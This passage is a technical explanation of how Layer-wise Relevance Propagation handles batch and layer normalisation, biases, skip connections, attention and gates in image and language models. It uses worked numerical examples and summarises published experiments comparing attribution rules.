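The product formula consists of one matrix for each linear layer, but networks such as the image classifier ResNet-50 also have batch normalisation, biases and skip connections. These parts can be fitted into the matrices in several ways, which all give the same network output but can give completely different heatmaps.

### Folding batch normalisation into a layer

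During training, batch normalisation rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. At inference it uses stored values instead, so it only multiplies by one constant and adds another:

$$\mathrm{BN}(z)=s\,(z-m)+t,\qquad s=\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{v+\delta}} .$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the stored mean and variance, $\lambda$ and $t$ are learned parameters, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

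A neighbouring linear layer can absorb these constants. Suppose the normalisation comes after the layer, and write $k_a$ for the bias of unit $a$. Substituting the unit's pre-activation for $z$ gives

$$s_a\Big(\sum_b w_{ab}x_b+k_a-m_a\Big)+t_a=\sum_b (s_aw_{ab})\,x_b+\big(s_a(k_a-m_a)+t_a\big).$$

The new weights are $s_aw_{ab}$ and the last bracket is the new bias. If the normalisation comes before the layer, each input has its own constants:

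$$\sum_b w_{ab}\big(s_b(x_b-m_b)+t_b\big)+k_a=\sum_b (w_{ab}s_b)\,x_b+\Big(k_a+\sum_b w_{ab}(t_b-s_bm_b)\Big).$$

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu et al., 2022) calls this kind of rewriting canonization. It replaces a network with one that computes the same function but has no layers that LRP handles badly. The reason for doing this, according to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), is that LRP is not implementation invariant, so two networks that compute the same function can get different explanations.

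Binder and colleagues assume that the layer after the normalisation absorbs it. In ResNet-50, which they use in their experiments, the normalisation comes directly after each convolution and before the ReLU. Because the ReLU separates the normalisation from the next convolution, the preceding convolution has to absorb it. This doesn't affect the product formula, which has one matrix for the fused layer in either case.

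When the normalisation comes first, fusion also has a problem at the borders of an image. Many convolutions pad their input with zeros so that the filter can reach the edge. The network adds these zeros after normalising, so they never receive the shift $t-sm$. A fused convolution with a single bias adds the shift everywhere, including over the padding.

Pahde and colleagues illustrate this with a normalisation that adds 1 to every value and a 2×2 filter of ones. Inside the image, the filter covers four shifted values, so the fused bias should be 4. At a corner, it covers only one image value and three zeros, so the bias should be 1. The corner value in their example is 1, so the correct output is 1 + 1 = 2, but a constant bias of 4 would give 5. They therefore use a separate bias for each position, which they compute by running an image filled with the shift through the original convolution.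 These biases depend on the size of the image but not on its content.

One could instead pad the original image with the value that the normalisation maps to zero, here −1. A single bias is then enough, but the padding also contributes, so LRP would assign relevance to it.

DenseNet, an image classifier in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, has a ReLU between the normalisation and the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues therefore swap the normalisation and the ReLU, then fuse the normalisation with the convolution. To keep the output the same, they replace the ReLU with a function that returns its input $x$ if $\mathrm{BN}(x)$ is positive and otherwise returns $x_0=m-t/s$, which the normalisation maps to zero.

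Their printed formula for this function is wrong for negative scales, though this may only be a misprint. It keeps $x$ only if $x<-x_0$, but the condition should be $x<x_0$. For example, if a normalisation maps $x$ to $-x+3$, then $x_0$ is 3. At $x=1$ the correct result is 2, but the printed formula replaces 1 with 3 and returns 0.

After the swap, LRP can also give relevance to a unit that was inactive in the original network. Suppose the normalisation subtracts 1 and a unit has the value 0.5. The original ReLU outputs 0, so the unit contributes nothing to the next layer. After the swap, the unit outputs 1. With a weight of 2 it contributes 2, so LRP can give it relevance. A bias of −2 cancels this contribution, so the network's output is unchanged.

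### One output, three explanations

A single unit is enough to show that the treatment of batch normalisation matters. Take weights (2, −1), inputs (1, 1) and no bias, followed by a normalisation that maps $z$ to $-z+3$. The pre-activation is 1 and the output is 2. The fused unit has weights (−2, 1) and a bias of 3, so its output is −2 + 1 + 3 = 2 as well. Under the z+ rule, three treatments give three different results:

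- Fusing the layers and ignoring the bias gives everything to input 2, which has the only positive contribution.
- Passing relevance unchanged through the normalisation gives everything to input 1, because its contribution to the original unit is 2 and that of input 2 is −1.
- Treating the normalisation as a layer of its own, with a bias that takes part in the rule, gives everything to the constant 3 and nothing to either input.

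Setting input 1 to zero raises the output from 2 to 4, while setting input 2 to zero lowers it from 2 to 1. Only the fused version gives the relevance to input 2, the input that supports the output.

The reversal comes from the negative scale. A positive scale after a linear layer multiplies all of a unit's contributions by the same positive number, which cancels in the shares of LRP-0, LRP-β, LRP-γ and the z+ rule. Fusing and bypassing the normalisation therefore give identical explanations if the backward pass also ignores biases. The explanations differ when the normalisation comes before the linear layer, because each input channel has its own scale, which changes the proportions between the contributions.

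LRP-0 doesn't need fusion if the normalisation also follows LRP-0 and the biases stay in the denominators. With $y$ for the normalised value, the share of $z$ in $y$ is $sz/y$, and an input's share of $z$ is $c/z$. Their product is $sc/y$, the fused share. In gradient form, the program keeps the normalisation's ordinary derivative, $s$. Bypassing the layer replaces this derivative with $y/z$, which changes it from −1 to 2 in the example.

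### What the experiments found

Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared fusion with bypassing the normalisation. They applied the z+ rule in the hidden layers of networks for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 colour photographs. The conference version adds VGG-16 on ImageNet. Judging the heatmaps by eye, they found fusion better for convolutional networks.

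In the CIFAR-10 network and VGG-16, batch normalisation directly follows each convolution, so any difference between the two treatments must come from negative scales or from biases, which Guillemot and colleagues include in the denominator when positive. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

For fully connected networks with batch normalisation, both treatments highlighted the whole centre of the image. Guillemot and colleagues suspect this is because MNIST digits always appear in the same place. However, their fully connected network without normalisation gave good heatmaps on the same digits, so the digits' position can't be the whole explanation.

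Guillemot and colleagues also describe earlier work that compared several rules for batch normalisation on MobileNet, ResNet and DenseNet, and led to a special rule intended to work more reliably across architectures. Such a rule keeps the normalisation as a separate step in the backward pass, whereas fusion removes it before LRP begins.

Pahde and colleagues measured the effect of canonization with several scores, using up to 640 images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The table shows their results for a common combination of rules, LRP-ε in fully connected layers and the z+ rule in convolutions. Faithfulness is the average drop in the class score as they blur the image, starting with the most relevant regions. Localisation is the fraction of relevance inside a box around the object. Sensitivity is how much the heatmap changes after small changes to the image, so lower is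 better.

| Network | Faithfulness, original → canonized | Localisation, original → canonized | Sensitivity, original → canonized |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.18 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 |

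Localisation improved in every network, but a heatmap can fall on the object even if the network relied on the background. Faithfulness is a more direct test of what the network used, and it didn't change for either ResNet. DenseNet-121 gained the most in faithfulness and was the only network whose heatmaps became less sensitive.

The effect of canonization also depends on the rule. Canonization raised faithfulness from 0.24 to 0.36 in ResNet-50 with the z+ rule throughout, but lowered it from 0.29 to 0.20 in EfficientNet-B0 with LRP-β at β = 1 in the convolutions. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this LRP-β rule suits EfficientNet poorly.

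Canonization often made the heatmaps for different classes more alike. On DenseNet-121, for example, the similarity score for the combination in the table rose from 0.39 to 0.48. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to heatmaps that concentrate on the object whichever class the user asks about. The score would also rise if the heatmaps lost class-specific evidence, so it's hard to tell whether this is an improvement.

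ImageNet photographs usually have the object in the centre, which makes localisation easier. Pahde and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Pascal VOC, whose images have more varied compositions. The pattern was similar. For ResNet-50 with the same combination of rules, faithfulness rose from 0.24 to 0.25 and localisation from 0.35 to 0.39.

They also tested a Relation Network, which answers questions about images of simple objects. Its last normalisation applies only to the image features, but the next layer also receives the question, so fusion must change only the weights on the image features. For complex questions, the share of the relevant objects' area covered by the highest-scoring pixels rose from 0.54 to 0.63, while faithfulness barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.46.

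They tried 1,296 combinations of γ values for LRP-γ in VGG-13, each with and without canonization. In the lowest layers, the best γ for faithfulness depended strongly on whether they had canonized the network. Comparing canonized and uncanonized networks under one fixed rule can therefore favour whichever one the rule suits.

### A normalisation that cannot be fused

Fusion works only because batch normalisation uses fixed constants at inference. Some older image networks use local renormalisation, which divides a unit's value by a quantity that depends on its neighbours:

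$$y_k=\frac{x_k}{\left(1+\eta\sum_i x_i^2\right)^{\kappa}} ,$$

where the sum includes $x_k$ itself, and $\eta$ and $\kappa$ are constants. The divisor changes with every image, so no fixed weights can replace it. Layer normalisation in transformers has the same problem.

Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, derive a rule from a first-order Taylor expansion. They compare the actual input with one in which only unit $k$ is active, which gives

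$$y_k\approx\frac{x_k}{(1+\eta x_k^2)^{\kappa}}-2\eta\kappa\sum_{j\ne k}\frac{x_kx_j^2}{\left(1+\eta\sum_i x_i^2\right)^{\kappa+1}} .$$

The first term belongs to unit $k$, and each term in the sum belongs to a neighbour that suppressed it. For two units with the value 1 and $\eta=\kappa=1$, the terms are 1/2 and −2/9. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 1.8 and −0.8. Treating the normalisation as the identity would give unit $k$ a share of 1 and its neighbour a share of 0.

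To compare the two treatments, they replaced pixels with random noise, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the falling class score, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the Taylor rule reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with LRP-ε at ε = 0.01, and from 56.13 to 53.82 with LRP-β at β = 1.

On 5,000 ImageNet images, it reduced the area by 26.84 at ε = 0.01 and by 35.84 at ε = 1, but increased it by 8.47 at ε = 100. With LRP-β, it increased the area only slightly, by 0.29 at β = 1 and 1.98 at β = 0. Results on the MIT Places scene dataset were similar. The identity was therefore a poor choice with the better LRP-ε settings but adequate with LRP-β.

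### Who gets the relevance of a bias?

Fusion removes the normalisation layers but usually leaves a bias, even if the original convolution had none. Under LRP-0, a bias $k$ in the denominator takes the fraction $k/z$ of the unit's relevance, so the inputs' shares sum to $1-k/z$. For the fused unit with contributions −2 and 1, a bias of 3 and an output of 2, the shares sum to −0.5. The sum is less than 1 when the bias and the pre-activation have the same sign, and more than 1 when they have opposite signs.

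Programs commonly let the bias absorb its share of the relevance, redistribute that share among the inputs, or drop the bias from the denominator. The table compares these options under LRP-0 for the fused unit and for the small network from earlier, at inputs (1, 2), with a bias of 2 added to the network's first hidden unit. This bias raises the network's output from 5 to 9.

| Treatment of the bias | Fused unit, output 2 | Small network, output 9 |
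|---|---|---|
| Absorb | (−2, 1), bias 3 | (0, 5), bias 4 |
| Redistribute equally | (−0.5, 2.5) | (2, 7) |
| Drop | (4, −2) | (1.33, 7.67) |
| Drop in output when each input is set to zero | (−2, 1) | (1, 5) |

Absorbing the bias breaks conservation between the inputs and the output, but it best matches the effect of removing inputs. Setting both inputs of the small network to zero lowers its output from 9 to 4. This change of 5 equals the total relevance of the inputs.

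ReLU networks are piecewise linear. At any one input, such a network equals a linear function $w\cdot x+b$, where $b$ combines the weights and biases of many layers, as Wang, Zhou and Bilmes explain in their *Bias Also Matters* slides. Gradient×input and LRP-0 explain only $w\cdot x$. Wang and colleagues argue that attribution methods usually overlook $b$ even though it also matters to the output.

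Redistributing the bias restores conservation but needs a rule for dividing it. Binder and colleagues' general Taylor formula from 2016 splits its constant term equally among the inputs, and a bias can be split the same way. But like the flat rule, an equal split gives relevance to inactive ReLU units, and modified derivatives can't represent that relevance.

Dropping the bias is the same as redistributing it in proportion to the contributions. If $C$ is the sum of the contributions, redistributing the bias $k$ adds $k\,c_b/C$ to each contribution $c_b$, which becomes $c_b(C+k)/C=c_b\,z/C$. Its share of $z$ is then $c_b/C$, the same as after removing the bias from the denominator. This method fails when the bias outweighs contributions of the opposite sign. In the fused unit, $C$ is −1 while the output is 2, so both inputs get the wrong sign.

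The z+ rule avoids these sign errors because it uses only positive contributions. For the fused unit, dropping the bias gives the full relevance of 2 to the second input. If the bias stays in the denominator, that input contributes 1 out of 4 and receives 0.5, and the other 1.5 goes to the bias. A negative bias never enters the denominator, so it doesn't change the column sum. Guillemot and colleagues repeat earlier advice to use zero or negative biases, but fusion can produce positive ones.

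In their 2025 experiments with LRP-β, Binder and colleagues kept biases in the forward pass but set them to zero in the backward pass. This matches their definition of the rule, which has no bias term, and means that biases cannot make column sums differ from 1. With zero biases in the backward pass, fusing and bypassing batch normalisation in ResNet-50 differ only in channels with a negative scale.

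Dropping biases restores conservation only by crediting the inputs with output that the network would produce even if the inputs were zero. But the effects in the table depend on zero being a sensible reference point. After batch normalisation, part of the bias comes from subtracting the average activation in the training data, and a user may prefer to compare an image with that average.

### Shares in a skip connection

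A skip connection adds the input $x$ of a block of layers to the block's result $g$, giving $y=x+g$. This addition is a linear layer with two weights of 1, so the LRP-0 shares are

$$\frac{x}{x+g}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{g}{x+g} .$$

At a skip connection that adds $x$ and $g$, the relevance shares $x/(x+g)$ and $g/(x+g)$ sum to 1 but can be very large when $x$ and $g$ nearly cancel. For $x=1$ and $g=-0.9$, $x+g$ is 0.1 and the shares are 10 and −9. LRP-ε with ε = 0.1 halves them to 5 and −4.5 and loses half the relevance. The z+ rule gives all the relevance to $x$ because $g$ is negative.

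In gradient form the large LRP-0 shares disappear, because the modified derivative passes through an addition unchanged. If the modified derivative at $y$ is $d$, the relevance of $y$ is $0.1d$. The shares split this into $d$ for $x$ and $-0.9d$ for $g$, which are $d$ times the values of $x$ and $g$.

The same holds for the whole block. Let $M_g$ be the attribution matrix of the layers that compute $g$, and let $D_g$ contain their modified derivatives. The input reaches $y$ both directly and through these layers, so the block's attribution matrix is

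$$M=\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{x}{x+g}\right)+M_g\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{g}{x+g}\right),$$

with the divisions entry by entry. Its columns sum to 1 if those of $M_g$ do. Writing $M_g$ as $\mathrm{diag}(x)\,D_g\,\mathrm{diag}(g)^{-1}$ cancels the values of $g$ and leaves

$$M=\mathrm{diag}(x)\,(I+D_g)\,\mathrm{diag}(x+g)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Ordinary backpropagation has $I+J_g$ in the same place, with $J_g$ for the Jacobian of the layers that compute $g$. Under the z+ rule, by contrast, a program that passes modified derivatives has to change the addition: in the example, $x$ gets $0.1d$ and $g$ gets 0.

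The large shares cause trouble when $y$ is small but its relevance isn't. This can happen if the layer above redistributes its biases equally. For example, if $y=0.1$ receives a relevance of 1, the addition passes on relevances of 10 and −9.

A program that propagates relevance directly also needs an explicit rule for the addition in a skip connection. Automatic differentiation would copy the full relevance to both $x$ and $g$, doubling the total. ResNet-50 has 16 of these additions, so if every other step conserved relevance, the total at the input would be $2^{16}=65{,}536$ times too large. Pahde and colleagues used the Zennit library with an additional step that exposes skip connections to the method.

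DenseNet's skip connections concatenate earlier outputs instead of adding them, so each value keeps its own relevance. If a value feeds several later blocks, its relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from them.

Skip connections can cause visible artifacts in the heatmaps even with a correct rule for the addition. Pahde and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern in their ResNet-50 heatmaps and traced it to the skip connections that reduce the resolution. These connections use a convolution that samples only every second position in each direction, so three quarters of the positions get no relevance through them.

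## What replaces the derivative in attention, normalisation and gates?

A linear layer has the same weights for every input, but transformers contain parts whose weights change. An attention layer computes from the text how much each word contributes to the others. A normalisation layer computes its divisor from the values it rescales, and a gate multiplies one signal by another. With a single input $x$, such a part has the form $w(x)\,x$, and gradient×input gives

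$$x\cdot\frac{d}{dx}\big[w(x)\,x\big]=w(x)\,x+x^2\,w'(x).$$

The first term is the output. The second comes from the change in the weight, and it makes the total attribution too large or too small. Changing the derivatives of the activation functions doesn't remove this second term, so LXT also changes the derivatives of the attention and normalisation layers.

### How far off the total is

A theorem by Euler gives the size of the error for products and normalisations. Suppose that multiplying all inputs by a positive number $t$ multiplies the output by $t^k$:

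$$f(tx)=t^k f(x).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t=1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=k\,f(x).$$

The left side is the total attribution under gradient×input. A ReLU network without biases has $k=1$, so its total equals the output. A product of two inputs has $k=2$, so its total is twice the output. A normalisation has $k=0$, because doubling all its inputs also doubles the divisor and leaves the output unchanged, so its total is zero.

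### Products and the half rule

At the inputs 2 and 3, the product $ab$ is 6 and its derivatives are 3 and 2. Gradient×input therefore assigns 6 to each factor, 12 in total. The half rule assigns 3 to each instead. Its stop-gradient form is

$$ab\;\longrightarrow\;\tfrac12\,ab+\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\tfrac12\,ab\right),$$

which leaves the output at 6 but halves both derivatives.

An older rule from work on recurrent networks treats one factor, the gate, as a constant, so the full relevance of 6 goes to the other factor, the signal. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* calls this the signal-take-all rule. Both rules conserve relevance, so conservation is not a reason to prefer either one.

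The doubled scores have a meaning, since setting either factor to zero removes the whole output of 6, but they can't both be shares of that 6. If we remove the factors one after the other, the first removal lowers the output by 6 and the second changes nothing. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each factor 3. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, and for a single product it agrees with the half rule.

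The half rule and the Shapley value no longer agree when a product has three factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* gives the example 2·3·4 = 24. The half rule assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the factors if the program computes (2·3)·4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2·(3·4). The Shapley value is 8 for each factor in both cases.

The paper then tests this on small networks with linear attention, a variant without the softmax. Such a layer multiplies three matrices, called queries, keys and values, and can multiply either the queries and keys or the keys and values first. Both versions compute the same function, but their attributions on MNIST digits were not fully correlated. Ordinary attention applies the softmax between the two products, so they can't be regrouped this way.

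### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales the values of one token, which is a word, a piece of a word or an image patch. With $m$ and $v$ for the mean and variance of these values, it computes

$$y_i=\frac{x_i-m}{\sqrt{v+\delta}},$$

usually followed by a learned scale and shift. Fusion doesn't work here, because $m$ and $v$ change with every input.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient×input passes only the fraction $\delta/(v+\delta)$ of the total relevance back through layer normalisation, where $v$ is the variance and $\delta$ is the small constant added to it. For a variance of 1 and a typical $\delta$ of 0.00001, that is about 0.001%. Without $\delta$, the fraction is exactly zero, by Euler's theorem.

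The individual scores need not be zero. For example, RMSNorm, which Llama models use, divides each value by the root mean square $r$ without subtracting the mean. For the inputs (1, 7), $r$ is 5 and the outputs are 0.2 and 1.4. If we explain the sum of the outputs, 1.6, gradient×input gives (0.168, −0.168). The larger input appears to count against the sum, although it supplies most of it.

Ali and colleagues' remedy is to hold the divisor constant in the backward pass:

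$$y_i=\frac{x_i-m}{\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\sqrt{v+\delta}\right)} .$$

The remaining operation subtracts the mean and multiplies by a constant, so LRP-0 can handle it like any other linear layer. In the RMSNorm example, the attribution becomes (0.2, 1.4), which sums to the score.

These shares differ from the effects of removing an input. Setting the second input to zero lowers $r$ to 0.71, so the first output grows from 0.2 to 1.41 and the score falls by only 0.19. Setting the first input to zero lowers the score by the same amount. Treating the divisor as constant ignores this compensation. It also ignores suppression, whereas the Taylor rule for local renormalisation assigned negative relevance to the neighbours that reduced a unit's output.

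How much damage the ordinary derivative does depends on where the normalisation sits. In BERT, it comes after each skip connection's addition, so all relevance has to pass through it. In GPT-2 and Llama, it comes at the start of each block, and the skip connection carries some relevance around it. These models also have a final normalisation before the output, which no skip connection bypasses.

### When a normalisation layer escapes its rule

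Software that installs the rule can miss a normalisation layer without reporting an error. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with timm, a library of pretrained image models. A program may install the rule by replacing the forward function of a general class of normalisation layers, but timm defines subclasses with their own forward functions, which the replacement doesn't reach. Those layers keep their ordinary derivative, and each token's relevance then sums to exactly zero.

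You can't see the problem in the heatmap either, because a map that sums to zero still has a brightest pixel. Nishankar and colleagues show this on five vision transformers that reduce the image's resolution in stages, using AttnLRP where it has a rule and plain gradients elsewhere. In the table, "pointing" is the fraction of 100 images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, and "sum" is the total relevance at the input divided by the class score, ideally 1.

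| Model | AttnLRP with gaps: pointing | AttnLRP with gaps: sum | HiLRP: pointing | HiLRP: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

On MaxViT-S, for example, the map pointed at the object in 89% of images even though its relevance summed to zero. A high pointing score is also easy to get here, because the objects are large and centred. The zero sums don't test AttnLRP's published rules, which don't cover these architectures.

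HiLRP sorts the operations in such networks into four types and has one rule for each:

- Linear maps use LRP-ε or LRP-γ.
- For a product of two activations, HiLRP holds one factor constant.
- For normalisations and gates, it holds the divisor or the gate constant.
- Operations that only rearrange values, such as cutting an image into windows, need no rule.

Each rule conserves relevance apart from biases and stabilisers, so any combination of them does too. To prevent silent errors, the program attaches its rules to the exact class of each layer and stops if a normalisation layer runs without a rule.

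HiLRP's own relevance sums are well below 1, and in four of the five models more than half the relevance is lost. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the loss to LRP-γ in the first layers. But the formula they give for that rule conserves relevance apart from the effect of a small stabiliser, so the cause is unclear.

### Two rules for attention

An attention head computes a new vector for each token as a weighted average over all tokens:

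$$y_j=\sum_i p_{ij}\,v_i,\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'}e^{s_{i'j}}} .$$

Here $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$. The score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of token $j$'s query vector and token $i$'s key vector, divided by a constant. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights $p_{ij}$ that sum to 1. A token can therefore affect the output through its value, its key or its query.

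Ali and colleagues derive the error of gradient×input for the whole head, assuming for simplicity that the scores and values both average to zero under the attention weights. The total relevance of the inputs then exceeds that of the outputs by twice the covariance between scores and values, multiplied by the derivatives from the layers above. The covariance counts twice because the scores depend on both keys and queries. The covariance is unlikely to be zero, since the network computes the scores and values from the same tokens.

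Their remedy is again to hold the weights constant:

$$y_j=\sum_i \mathrm{sg}(p_{ij})\,v_i .$$

Attention then becomes a linear layer whose weights vary with the input. All relevance goes to the values and none to the keys and queries. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also sends relevance through the attention weights. For example, a head with two tokens and one number per vector might have a query of 1, keys of 1.10 and 0, and values of 4 and 8. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 3 + 2 = 5. CP-LRP assigns 3 and 2 to the values, whereas AttnLRP takes three steps.

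1. The half rule splits each term between weight and value. The values receive 1.5 and 1, and so do the weights.
2. The softmax keeps its ordinary derivative. A score receives $s_i\big(R_{p_i}-p_i\sum_{i'}R_{p_{i'}}\big)$, where $R_{p_i}$ is the relevance of weight $i$. This gives −0.41 for the first score and 0 for the second.
3. The half rule splits the −0.41 between the first key and the query, −0.21 each.

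In the next table, each token's attribution combines its value and its key. In the last row, either a token's value and key are both set to zero, or the query is set to zero.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.29 | 1 | −0.21 | 2.09 |
| Gradient×input | 2.18 | 2 | −0.82 | 3.35 |
| Drop in output when set to zero | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

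CP-LRP conserves the output of 5 but misses the effect of the query, which lowers the output by shifting attention toward the token with the smaller value. Without the query, both weights would be 0.5 and the output would be 6. AttnLRP gives the query the correct negative sign, but its relevances sum to only 2.09 instead of 5.

The loss occurs in the softmax. In matrix form, the column for weight $p_j$ sums to

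$$s_j-\sum_i p_is_i ,$$

the score minus the weighted average score, where conservation would need 1. If all scores are equal, every column sums to zero, and the half of the head's relevance that went to the weights disappears.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* describes AttnLRP's rules as locally conserving, which is true of the half rule but not of its softmax rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* acknowledges this lack of conservation and defends it. A softmax returns positive weights even when all scores are zero, so part of its output acts like a bias, as with the sigmoid.

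In code, AttnLRP needs the stop-gradient form of the half rule at both products and no change to the softmax. In the paper's measurements, this implementation ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT as computing relevance explicitly at every layer, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B.

### Gates and state-space models

Mamba is a language model that replaces attention with a running state. At each token $t$ it updates the state $h_t$ and reads out a result:

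$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t,\qquad y_t=C_th_t .$$

In older state-space models, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are fixed, so the layer is linear. Mamba computes them from the input, which lets it keep some tokens in the state and drop others. Suppose $B$ and $C$ both equal the input, the input is 2 and the state starts at zero. The output is 2·2·2 = 8, but gradient×input gives 24, three times the output, because the output is the cube of the input ($k=3$).

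*MambaLRP* (2024), by Rezaei Jafari, Montavon, Müller and Eberle, changes the backward pass in three places.

- For the SiLU it uses the identity rule.
- In the state-space layer it holds $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ constant. In the example this gives 4·2 = 8.
- Where a gate multiplies the layer's result, it uses the half rule.

With the second change, the output at the second token is a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

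$$y_2=C_2A_2B_1\,x_1+C_2B_2\,x_2 .$$

The factors in front of $x_1$ and $x_2$ act as attention weights, so this rule is the counterpart of CP-LRP. MambaLRP treats these input-dependent factors as constants, but at the gate it assigns half of the relevance to the factor that controls the signal, which also depends on the input.

Many current language models have gates in their feed-forward blocks too, where one branch passes through a SiLU and then multiplies the other. Ernst and colleagues used the half rule in these gates and in attention, and held the divisor constant in the normalisation layers.

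### Which change matters most?

Ali and colleagues tested their two rules separately and kept the ordinary derivative everywhere else. For text, they began with a sentence of placeholder tokens and restored the original words, starting with the most relevant. The score is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. The table shows five of their nine datasets, including film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), molecules (BACE) and tweets labelled by emotion.

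| Dataset | Gradient×input | Constant attention weights | Constant divisor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| IMDB | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Tweets (emotion) | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| BACE | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| MNIST | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

The constant divisor accounts for most of the gain. Holding only the attention weights constant helped much less, and on IMDB and BACE it did slightly worse than plain gradient×input. A second test removed the least relevant words first and measured the error in the output. On SST-2, holding the divisor constant reduced this error from 2.10 to 1.78, and adding the attention rule reduced it further to 1.56, a larger gain from that rule than in the first test.

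With both rules, the total attribution was close to the model's output, and the remaining differences probably came from biases. For gradient×input on MNIST, the total tended to fall as the output rose.

They used the rules to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the prediction most strongly towards a positive review, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" were among those that pushed it most strongly towards a negative one.

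### Should relevance flow through the attention weights?

Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP ignores how the model computes its attention weights. A word can matter because it directs attention to another word, and CP-LRP assigns it no relevance for that. They tested AttnLRP on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and report that it was more faithful than the existing methods.

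*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* compared the two approaches on a grammar task, using about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences. In each sentence, a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Each method explained the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verb forms. The table shows how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens when the model's prediction was correct. ALTI-Logit also holds the attention weights constant. It adds up the contributions of the model's blocks but doesn't trace those of the feed-forward blocks back to other tokens.

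| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient×input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 | – | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | 0.560 | 0.641 | – | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.867 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.885 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.614 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

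AttnLRP did best on Llama and beat CP-LRP on BERT, but both methods with constant attention weights beat it on GPT-2. The paper does not explain the difference between model families. On Llama, the feed-forward gates may contribute, because the two methods also use different rules for products. The test also assumes that the model relied on the grammatical subject. A model could reach the correct verb from other cues, and a faithful explanation would then score badly.

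*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* instead compares relevance scores with the change in output after removing one token. On BERT models for SST and IMDB reviews, CP-LRP correlated better with these changes than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete many tokens in order of relevance. Removing one token misses evidence that also appears elsewhere in the text, and removing many produces unnatural inputs, so neither standard is clearly right.

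The paper suggests two reasons why the softmax causes errors. The first is that equal scores produce a uniform attention pattern that reflects no evidence, yet LRP spreads relevance evenly over it. This doesn't fit the paper's own softmax rule, which returns zero when all scores are zero. The second, more convincing reason is that when the scores are large but similar, removing one input can change the weights a lot, which a derivative at the current scores doesn't capture.

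Nishankar and colleagues chose constant weights for HiLRP because they conserve more relevance. In their comparison, CP-LRP, which uses constant weights, kept 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29. On the vision transformer ViT-B, however, the softmax rule located objects better. They also found that a common faithfulness measure, the correlation between attributions and the effect of masking image regions, couldn't separate any of the methods they tested. Its averages lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while the scores for single images typically varied by 0.23. Masking barely changes the output of these models.

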